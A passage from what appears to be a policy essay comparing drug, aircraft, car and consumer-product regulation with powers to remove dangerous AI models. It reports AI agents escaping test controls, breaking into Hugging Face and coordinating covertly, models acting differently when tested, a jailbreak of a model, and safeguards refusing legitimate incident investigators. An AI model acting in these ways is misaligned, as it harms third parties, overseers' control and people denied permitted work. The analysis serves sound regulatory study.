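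The people who suffered because a useful drug arrived late are harder to count. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably improving their quality. His critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962, so the law could not explain the whole decline. Officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to be slow, because they can expect hearings and headlines if they approve a bad drug, whereas nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a good one had arrived a year earlier.

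### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certifies the design of an airliner, then the factory's production system, and then each aircraft built there. The manufacturer must show that the design meets detailed safety standards. If the FAA does not decide, the manufacturer cannot deliver the aircraft to airlines. The agency says certification usually takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for a changed version of an existing one.

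The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf under its Organization Designation Authorization programme. The manufacturers' engineers know the designs best, and the FAA would need many more staff to replace them. But critics told Good Morning America that the programme created a conflict of interest, since the people doing the checks work for the company that wants the certificate.

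The 737 MAX tested both this delegation and the FAA's treatment of design changes. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure recounted its history in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after an 18-month investigation. The FAA certified the first MAX on 8 March 2017 as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft it first certified in 1967. A manufacturer must generally bring a changed design up to current standards, but the FAA can accept older standards for parts that the change does not affect, or where full compliance would be impractical.

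The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without costly simulator training, and removed references to MCAS from their manuals. According to the House report, as quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra training requirements.

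On 29 October 2018 a MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

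The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China and the European Union had already done so. Such emergency orders take effect immediately, and this one lasted 20 months. The FAA had required Boeing to prove compliance before the MAX could carry passengers, but once the aircraft was certified, the agency waited for its own evidence before grounding it.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. Peter DeFazio, the committee's Democratic chairman, replied that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, denied that the system was broken but accepted that it could improve. DeFazio's criticism is the more convincing, even allowing for the report's partisan origin, because passengers should be able to take a certificate as evidence of more than correct paperwork. Delegation was only part of the problem. Plane & Pilot's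 *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that the FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts, so more government engineers might not have been enough. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act for it.

Despite the MAX, flying is very safe. Between 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger jet killed more than one person. Certification is part of the reason, along with pilot training, air traffic control and the investigation of every serious accident.

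Certification can also keep safety equipment out of aircraft. Small private planes went for decades without instruments that show the wing's angle to the oncoming air and help pilots avoid a stall, partly because certifying the instruments was expensive. The FAA simplified their approval in 2014.

### Cars and recall by software update

Carmakers do not need NHTSA's approval to sell a new model, and sales continue unless the agency acts. NHTSA writes safety standards, and manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles comply. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that this also applies to new technology such as self-driving systems (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025).

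A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must report it and recall the vehicles. If it does not, NHTSA has to establish the defect itself. Its investigators usually begin with a preliminary evaluation of complaints and crash reports, and may follow it with a more detailed engineering analysis. If they find a defect, NHTSA must give the manufacturer a hearing before it can order a recall. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, a manufacturer that challenges the order in court does not have to fix the vehicles while the case continues. NHTSA therefore relies mainly on voluntary recalls, as the CPSC does. But unlike the CPSC, it can name a company publicly without a waiting period. David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA, said this helped the agency secure the recall of millions of defective Takata airbags.

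Tesla's recall of its Autopilot driver-assistance system shows how a recall works when the product is software. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes. According to its report *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA set aside 489 of these because the data were inadequate, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. At least 13 of the 467 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them paying attention.

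Tesla said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, filed on 12 December 2023, that it disagreed with the agency's analysis but would recall 2,031,220 vehicles to settle the matter. It sent out new software, so no owner had to visit a garage. The update made warnings more prominent and added checks and a lockout for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

The investigation had taken 28 months, but the update spread quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had dealt with 90 per cent of the vehicles by the end of March 2024 and 99 per cent by the end of 2025. By contrast, the CPSC's staff reported that about 6 per cent of recalled products already in people's homes were corrected.

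Installing an update does not necessarily remove the danger. On 25 April 2024, after identifying 20 crashes of updated vehicles, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the fix worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) states that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall. Because a carmaker can change its software at any time without permission, the regulator may have difficulty establishing which version was dangerous and which was supposed to fix it.

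Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem, repeatedly driving past stopped school buses. The company updated their software by 17 November 2025 and announced a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The taxis continued to carry passengers, so a "recall" can mean changing a product without taking it off the road. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said every car had it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

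Some investigations find no serious danger. In April 2026 NHTSA closed one into a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. The agency had reports of about 100 crashes but no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Requiring approval in advance might have delayed the feature for years to prevent minor damage.

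In other cases, waiting for evidence has led to deaths. General Motors sold cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. Some of its engineers knew of the fault about ten years before the company began recalling the cars in 2014, and NHTSA had twice decided against a formal investigation. A compensation fund later linked the switch to 124 deaths.

Self-certification can hold back useful products too, because a new design may not fit an old standard. American rules were written for headlights with separate high and low beams, which ruled out adaptive headlights that dim only the part of the beam shining at other drivers. In 2013 Toyota asked NHTSA to allow them, and the agency did so in 2022, long after European drivers had them.

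### The European model

For many products, from toys to medical devices, European Union law combines a company's own checks with supervision by public authorities. Before sale, the manufacturer must test the product against the legal requirements and document the results, a process called conformity assessment. For many products it can do this alone, but riskier ones need a certificate from an independent "notified body". The manufacturer then signs a declaration that the product complies and puts the CE mark on it. National market surveillance authorities can inspect products already on sale and order companies to withdraw or recall them. A product that changes substantially generally needs a new assessment. The AI Act applies this model to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, although those duties have yet to take effect. Most providers will be able to assess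 their own systems. General-purpose models do not need a CE mark, and the Commission oversees them under separate powers.

This model also produces both kinds of error. For years the French company PIP sold CE-marked breast implants, many of them filled with unapproved industrial silicone, and its notified body did not discover this. The EU responded in 2017 with stricter rules for medical devices. Notified bodies then lacked the capacity to recertify existing devices in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines because hospitals risked losing products they needed.

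The table compares the four regimes with the CPSC.

| Regime | When the authority acts | Who must prove what | If the authority is silent | How long it takes | Changes to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (drugs) | Before sale; it can withdraw approval later | The company must show that the drug is safe and works | Trials may begin after 30 days, but sales may not | Years of trials, then about a year of review | Major changes need approval; makers of AI medical devices can get planned changes approved in advance |
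| FAA (aircraft) | Before delivery; it can ground aircraft later | The manufacturer must show that the design meets the standards | The manufacturer cannot deliver | Five to nine years for a new type, three to five for a changed one | Design changes need approval, sometimes under older standards |
| NHTSA (cars) | Mostly after sale | The manufacturer certifies compliance; NHTSA must establish a defect | Sales continue | No wait before sale; 28 months from investigation to recall for Tesla's Autopilot | No approval needed, including for software updates |
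| European product law | After sale, though riskier products first need a notified body's certificate | The manufacturer must document conformity; the authority must show a breach or a risk | Sales continue, unless the product still needs a certificate | Depends on the product and on the notified body's capacity | A substantial change generally needs a new assessment |
| CPSC (consumer products) | Mostly after sale | The commission must show a substantial hazard; makers of children's products must have them tested | Sales continue | Within 20 business days for a Fast Track recall; usually over a year for a contested one | No approval needed; children's products need new tests after a material change |

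## Where the comparison with product safety holds and where it fails

The product-safety argument holds that because governments may remove products that pose unreasonable risks, and AI models are products that companies sell to the public, a government body should be able to remove dangerous models. The argument works well for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, but badly for a model that people have already downloaded. It barely applies to a model that does harm before anyone sells it.

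### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

The first premise is ordinary American law. CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Launches National Recall Fraud Effort* (2026) describes the agency's job as protecting the public from "unreasonable risks of injury". But Congress has never applied this principle to everything people buy, as the exemption for guns shows. Even if an AI model is a product, Congress would have to decide to put it under a regulator.

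Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. *AI-Relevant Regulation* compares AI directly with consumer goods and suggests that the CPSC's testing and certification rules are especially useful for thinking about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants state law to treat frontier models as products because their developers control the design, training data and safety mechanisms. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses the AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would do something similar in federal law.

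These last two proposals are about liability. As Lawfare explains, product liability lets people sue after they have been harmed, whereas a regulator such as the FDA sets requirements that a company must meet before release. A court could treat a chatbot as a product and award damages without any agency gaining the power to take it off the market.

Anthropic comes closer to endorsing removal. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

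Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to state and local rules on how developers design, train, evaluate or release models. A statute he has drafted would leave states free to regulate how people use AI and to apply general laws such as consumer protection. His objection is to a patchwork of state rules, so it doesn't rule out a single federal regulator. But if the law should target how AI is used, a model looks less like a toaster and more like steel, which goes into thousands of products that the law regulates separately.

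The AI Now Institute raises a related difficulty in its study of the FDA. Drug regulators scrutinize a product most closely for a particular end use, where the company can show that it is safe and effective. Nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model, so this kind of review may fit a medical chatbot better than the model it is built on.

### What a regulator needs from a product

A regulator first has to identify what it is removing. The certificate for a children's product must describe it closely enough to match that product and no other. A set of model weights can be identified this precisely because it is a computer file, and anyone with two copies can check whether they are identical. The service that customers use is harder to identify. An order that named only the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would not have distinguished the guarded version from the other one.

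The product must also be defective. A toaster that catches fire is defective because nobody wants a toaster to do that. Being good at finding software flaws doesn't make a model defective, just as being sharp doesn't make a kitchen knife defective. The developer intended the model to have this ability, and the people who repair those flaws want it too.

A weak safeguard is a better candidate for a defect. But if every safeguard is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, as Anthropic argued in opposing the Fable 5 order, a regulator would need a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. The closest thing to an ordinary defect is a model that attacks systems its user never asked it to touch, since hardly any customer would want that.

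Product law doesn't require the victim to be the buyer. The Peloton treadmill, for example, hurt its owners' children. A chatbot that encouraged a user to harm himself would easily fit the comparison with product safety. A cyberattack carried out with AI fits less well, because the victim may have no connection with the developer. The AI Now Institute points out that the organisation using an AI system is often different from the people it uses the system on, such as job applicants, who may have no way to opt out. Customer complaints would therefore miss much of the harm.

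Regulators of consumer goods can usually count injuries. NHTSA had 956 crashes to review in the Tesla case. For AI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges 80 known incidents at OpenAI, but it is hard to turn that number into a rate without knowing how many times the models ran, what they did each time and how serious the results were. For the worst harms, even a perfect count would be no use because it would stay at zero until the first disaster. Drug regulators deal with this problem by making companies run trials before sale. AISI's simulated attacks are a rough equivalent, but they cover only the dangers someone thought to simulate.

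A recall also needs a seller whom the regulator can order to act. Hosted frontier models meet this condition better than many household goods do, because a few large companies run them. The Commerce Department reached Anthropic with a single letter. The developer of an open-weight model, however, may be in another country, and anyone with a copy of the model can pass it on.

The last requirement is a remedy that reverses the sale, and a hosted model is much easier to recall than a physical product. Anthropic received its letter on 12 June and disabled a model that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It didn't need to find the customers or have them return anything. Recalls of physical goods miss most of the items already in people's homes. They also attract fraud, and in April 2026 the CPSC asked the public how to prevent it.

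Switching off a hosted model is also easy to undo, and Fable 5 was back within three weeks. Because models are so easy to switch off and restore, a power to suspend them is more attractive than it would be for drugs or aircraft, but the same ease removes a practical check on its misuse. A regulator that needs a company's help to find two million heaters has to persuade the company, or a judge, that the heaters are dangerous, while a department that can withdraw a model worldwide with one letter has less need to persuade anyone.

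### A hosted model that changes every week

Suppose a regulator finds a hosted model unsafe and its developer releases a new version the following week. If the regulator has to follow the CPSC's formal procedure, the developer could replace the model dozens of times before a final order and argue each time that the unsafe version no longer exists.

Under the rules for children's products, a manufacturer that makes a material change can retest only the component that changed, against only the rules that the change affects. This approach would suit the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June, because an evaluator could test the classifier without repeating every examination of the model. It would suit retraining much less well, because further training in one subject can change how a model behaves in another.

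The AI Now Institute describes a drug as a fixed object, and AI systems as variable and in need of continuous monitoring. An order against a hosted model should therefore probably describe the behaviour that has to stop rather than the version that showed it. The regulator would need continuing access to check later versions.

The settlement over Fable 5 was a little like a CPSC corrective action plan, in which the agency negotiates promises from a company. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction after Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks". However, that phrase gives no test for whether Anthropic has kept its promise.

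Repairs also have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. A regulator that looked only at blocked attacks would overlook these interruptions and count the repair as a complete success.

### A model that someone else has altered

Many companies build products on models they didn't make, and the CPSC's existing powers fit best when those products are physical objects. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that chatbots in toys it had reviewed would talk to children about sex and tell them where to find dangerous things in the house. Mondaq's *Playtime With AI?* adds that OpenAI suspended one of these toys, a teddy bear, from using its service. OpenAI could disable the bear's chatbot this way without physical access to the toys. A regulator could do the same by ordering a model's developer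 to cut off a dangerous product built on it.

This doesn't help if the toymaker has its own copy of the model. A regulator can pursue a business that buys toasters, rewires them and sells them on, as well as the original manufacturer. A similar rule for AI would have to define who counts as a seller. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill covers those who make an AI model available to others in the course of business, whether by hosting, licensing or reselling it, or by fine-tuning it for resale. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often for a special purpose, and it can remove safeguards.

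The bill is about liability, but a recall law could borrow the definition. A CPSC-style regulator could then order a company to stop selling its altered version while leaving the original on the market. It would have more trouble acting against a person who removes the safeguards at home, sells nothing and posts the result under a false name. The regulator would also have to decide how much to blame the original developer. The institute argues that developers have exclusive control over a model's safety mechanisms, which is true of a hosted service but not once they publish the weights. A developer who could easily have foreseen the alteration might still deserve some blame for publishing the weights.

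### Harm before any sale: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests internally, with reduced safeguards and with controls meant to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round those controls. They compromised parts of the company's research systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. None of this was part of the tasks OpenAI had set. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

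Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that Sol also took part, and that the agents had set up an unauthorised message board where they shared information and coordinated without human direction. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research described in Mint's *When AI learns to cheat*.

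Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, when the company still did not know whose agents had attacked it or which model they used. Its investigators tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. They found no sign that the intruders had tampered with the public models and datasets on the site.

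OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

A regulator with CPSC-style powers could have done almost nothing. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the research model, and that it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. There were no sales to reverse or stock to collect. A regulator could have suspended Sol, which was already available to customers, but they were not using it under the conditions of the test. An emergency order would have come too late, because even OpenAI did not notice the attack for six days.

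The shutdown orders in the AI Kill Switch Act would go somewhat further than product law here, because they wouldn't depend on a sale. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a loss of control is one of the emergencies that would justify an order. Someone would still have to notice it and tell the Department of Homeland Security.

California took a different approach on 16 November, when Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "knowingly tested a dangerous product". Despite that phrase, the suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. People can bring a nuisance claim against a factory over its fumes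 without having bought anything from it. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to install monitoring, secure its test environments and pay $2,500 per violation. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state has yet to prove its allegations.

Whatever the court decides, the remedies California wants suit this case better than a recall would, because they concern how a company runs a dangerous activity. American law already regulates laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens in this way. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before possessing a listed germ or toxin, accept inspections and report any release. The government can suspend its registration. These duties apply whether or not the laboratory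 sells anything. The main obstacle to copying the scheme for AI is that it relies on a list of dangers known in advance, such as the anthrax bacterium, while a developer may not know what a new model can do until it has begun the tests that the rules are supposed to make safe.

### An open-weight model that people have already copied

When the CPSC announced a recall of some magnetic toy robots, owners could get a refund by sending the seller a photo of the toys in the trash, according to CPSC's *CHE-US Recalls Magnetic Robot Toys Due to Risk of Serious Injury*. The photo is decent evidence that a child no longer has the toys. This method would not work for a model with open weights. A photo of a deleted file wouldn't show that the owner had kept no copies, and a refund would be little incentive to delete the file because people usually download open weights for free.

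A product regulator could still order the developer to stop distributing the model and forbid platforms and cloud companies from offering it, just as shops may not sell a recalled crib. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, and the order would probably reduce casual use a good deal. It would do much less to stop a criminal group or a foreign government with its own machines.

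Recovering 99 per cent of the copies of a model might achieve very little, because any remaining copy can be duplicated for everyone who wants one and never wears out. Most recalled toasters stay in people's kitchens too, but each one mainly endangers a single household and eventually breaks.

An order to delete an open-weight model could even do harm, because attackers would keep using the model after law-abiding users had deleted it. Hugging Face's investigators relied on an open-weight model when the commercial ones refused to help. If a regulator had made them delete it a month earlier, the intrusion would still have happened, and they would have taken longer to understand it.

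A power to block open weights is therefore most useful before publication, which makes it much closer to drug approval than to the CPSC's usual work. A regulator can reverse a mistaken refusal after a month's delay, but it cannot reverse a mistaken publication. This justifies more caution with open weights than with a hosted service, though the case weakens once an equally capable model is available to download. A legislature could also require developers to offer a powerful model as a hosted service for some months before publishing its weights, so that problems have time to appear while the model can still be switched off. This would delay researchers who need the weights, and it would catch only the problems that appear in those months.

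### A developer in another country

The CPSC has trouble with foreign sellers even when the product is physical. In late 2025 Senator Rick Scott introduced a bill about goods sold directly to Americans from China. If a seller did not give the CPSC a timely and adequate answer, and the agency found a substantial hazard, the law would presume the finding was correct and let the agency order a recall. Mondaq's *Bill That Would Have Given CPSC Fast Lane For Ordering Recalls* reports that the bill did not leave committee that year. It also reports that the last recall case contested to the end ran from August 2012 to August 2021, which is why a faster process might appeal to the agency.

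Customs officers can seize an imported physical product at the border, but a model's weights arrive as a download. A regulator could still act against the American companies that host the model, sell access to it or list its app. Congress took this approach with TikTok in 2024, when it barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The EU's AI Act requires most providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it before they offer a general-purpose model there, so that the Commission has a contact in the EU.

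Both methods work only if the developer or its distributors want access to the market. They would stop a hospital from buying a banned Chinese model, but they would not stop a hacker from downloading it.

An order against a domestic company is less effective when a foreign model with the same ability remains available. When Anthropic investigated the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 order, it found that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted to show that the order was unnecessary. If the results were accurate, the government took Fable 5 away from its customers for 18 days while the ability that had alarmed it remained available from a company under no order. An order can still make sense if the domestic model is much easier to misuse or has far more users,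 but the regulator ought to check this before it acts.

### What other regimes could supply

The CPSC's powers would suit hosted chatbots and the products that companies build on them if Congress extended the law to software and to harms other than physical injury. The duty to report hazards promptly would also apply, and might be the most useful part, since a developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own models. Regulators need to decide whether to allow an open-weight release before publication, as they do with drugs before sale, and internal tests need rules like those for pathogen laboratories.

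That leaves the general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list and whose developer keeps changing it. For this, the AI Now Institute looks to financial regulation. Bank supervisors oversee an institution over many years instead of approving one product. They examine its books, ask how it would cope with a hypothetical crisis, and can restrict its activities before it fails. An AI regulator could similarly ask a developer to show how quickly it would notice 700 agents leaving a test environment, and limit its testing if noticing would take six days.

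Banks are easier to supervise than AI in one respect, because a regulator can express a bank's safety margin in dollars, while there is no agreed unit for measuring the danger of AI. Bank supervisors still failed to prevent the 2008 crisis, partly because they, like the banks, had underestimated risks that they could in principle have measured.

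## What counts as unsafe and how much proof is needed

None of the main legal tests for stopping a dangerous product or AI model states how probable the harm must be. Testing can bound a model's failure rate under test conditions, but estimating the probability of a disaster from that rate takes a good deal of guesswork. The outcome of many cases would therefore depend on who has to prove what.

### Four legal tests

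American product law lets the CPSC act against an "unreasonable" risk. The D.C. Circuit explained that word in *Forester v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1977), a challenge to the commission's bicycle rules. The court held that a rule is justified, even without a "body count," if the severity of an injury, multiplied by its likelihood, outweighs the harm that the rule does to manufacturers and consumers.

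The court upheld a requirement to cap the ends of control cables. Frayed cables cause only minor punctures, but caps are cheap and don't affect how a bicycle works. The court sent back a limit on protruding parts because the commission had not considered how useful many of those parts were. It also sent back a minimum handlebar width of 14 inches because the record contained no evidence that narrower handlebars were dangerous.

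The case arose under an older statute, the Federal Hazardous Substances Act, but the Consumer Product Safety Act uses the same phrase. By the same reasoning, a regulator could stop an AI model before it hurt anyone, but would need evidence about that model's dangers and about what its users would lose. A ban can also come before the first sale, because the U.S. Code's *Banned hazardous products* section covers a product that "is being, or will be" distributed, though the commission must first complete its full rule-making procedure.

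The emergency test is narrower. Under the U.S. Code, the CPSC must persuade a federal judge that the risk of death or serious harm is both unreasonable and imminent. It does not have to compare costs and benefits before it sues, but the judge may still consider costs in deciding whether the risk is unreasonable.

The EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" is much broader. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The label brings extra duties but does not establish that a model is unsafe. To restrict or recall the model, the Commission must still show that doing so is necessary and appropriate.

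The fourth test is only a proposal. Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

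The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". The harm itself could be years away, because the definition only requires the risk to be present or impending. A model that might one day help someone build a biological weapon arguably presents that risk now, so on this reading "imminent" adds almost nothing. A court might read the definition more narrowly because the section is about emergency orders, but Congress could avoid the argument by saying how soon the harm must be expected.

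The FRONTIER Act contains a balancing test like the one in *Forester*, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this as the benchmark for the private organisations that would assess the largest developers. The Secretary would not have to apply it before issuing an emergency order.

| Test | Harm it covers | What the authority must show | Does it weigh the product's benefits? |
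|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable risk (US product law) | Death, injury, and serious or frequent illness | Severity and likelihood of injury outweigh the harm done by the rule | Yes |
| Imminent hazard (US product law) | Death, serious illness or severe injury | A risk that a judge accepts is both imminent and unreasonable | Not before suing, though the judge may |
| Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | The model is in the category, and the measure is necessary and appropriate | Yes, because measures must be proportionate |
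| Imminent catastrophic risk (FRONTIER Act, a bill) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A foreseeable and material risk that is present or impending | Not for an emergency order |

### Capability, propensity, safeguards and marginal risk

People who call a model dangerous may mean quite different things, which call for different evidence.

*Capability* is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. AISI measured this on its hardened cyber range. Capability alone is weak grounds for a ban because defenders want the same skill.

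*Propensity* is a model's tendency to do harmful things that nobody asked for, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks. It may be high or low regardless of how capable the model is.

*Safeguards* are measures that stop a capability or a propensity from causing harm, such as classifiers, account checks, monitoring and sealed test environments. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, notes that containment lowers the chance that a failure leads to harm but doesn't make the model fail less often. A developer that has contained every failure so far has therefore learned something about its containment, but rather little about how the model would behave without it.

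*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds compared with what is already available. Anthropic appealed to marginal risk when it argued that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

The FRONTIER Act handles that argument awkwardly. It covers help with weapons only if the help "is not publicly available", so Anthropic could say that the help was publicly available from Kimi. But the Act's separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, and Kimi is a foundation model. That limit may be meant to stop developers from using each other's releases as an excuse. That aim is reasonable, since otherwise the first careless developer would set the standard for everyone, but the Secretary could then suspend a model without making the public much safer.

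### What a number of test runs can prove

Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that it succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The standard exact method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent, so the model might succeed rarely or more often than not.

The later checkpoint's six successes in ten give an interval of about 26 to 88 per cent, which overlaps heavily with the earlier checkpoint's interval. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone could produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. AISI had other reasons to think the later checkpoint was better, including its success on a second range, but a regulator could not have proved that from this range alone.

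A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of runs. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *q* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest rate that the clean record leaves plausible. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) explains that doctors use it to bound the risk of complications that have not happened yet.

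According to *R-BED*, it takes 29 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, 299 to show that it is below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. Even a rate just below 0.1 per cent would mean nearly a thousand failures in a million uses. The strength of OpenAI's claim that Astra went beyond its authorised target 0 per cent of the time therefore depends on how many runs it was based on.

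These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Many published results meet neither condition. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how developers report their tests. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, which is weak evidence about other tasks. An Anthropic result used "Pass@30", which counts a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts. A Google report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity.

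A model's success rate depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of single attempts at a task will solve it 41 per cent of the time with five attempts and 96 per cent of the time with thirty. A legal threshold such as "solves 50 per cent of tasks" would therefore need to specify the number of attempts allowed.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that for any limit on the number of test runs, some harms are so rare that a clean result tells the tester almost nothing about them. A model that does something disastrous once in a million uses will get through 10,000 runs without incident 99 per cent of the time, and a perfectly safe model will do so every time. A tester who sees 10,000 clean runs therefore has little more reason than before to think the model is the safe one.

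### Problems that more runs cannot fix

A test can also measure the wrong thing, however often someone repeats it.

One cause is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers don't bring out everything the model can do. Although a successful attack proves that the model could do it under those conditions, a failed one may only show that the testers had too little time, money or skill. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's token limit. Regulators should therefore accept a claim that a model "cannot" do something only if it comes with the budget and tools the testers used, and perhaps with a safety margin for attackers who have more.

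A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Adding more kinds of test may not solve this problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that if a model adopts one strategy for all situations it takes to be tests, that strategy shapes everything the testers observe. A thousand varied tests may then reveal little more than the strategy itself. Evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as logs of its behaviour in ordinary use, would be more useful, but regulators mostly can't get such logs before release.

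Simulated targets add their own errors because they can be easier or harder to attack than real ones. AISI's hardened range gave models more initial access than AISI intended, which made the attack easier. A simulation can also make an attack harder if it leaves out the careless employee who would have clicked on a malicious link.

Testers often switch safeguards off. The results are a good guide to what could happen if someone stole the model or published its weights, or if the developer ran it internally without the safeguards, but not to how the safeguarded service that customers buy will behave. To judge that service, testers need to run the same tests with the safeguards on and off. *R-BED* recommends comparing the highest plausible rate with the safeguard to the lowest plausible rate without it.

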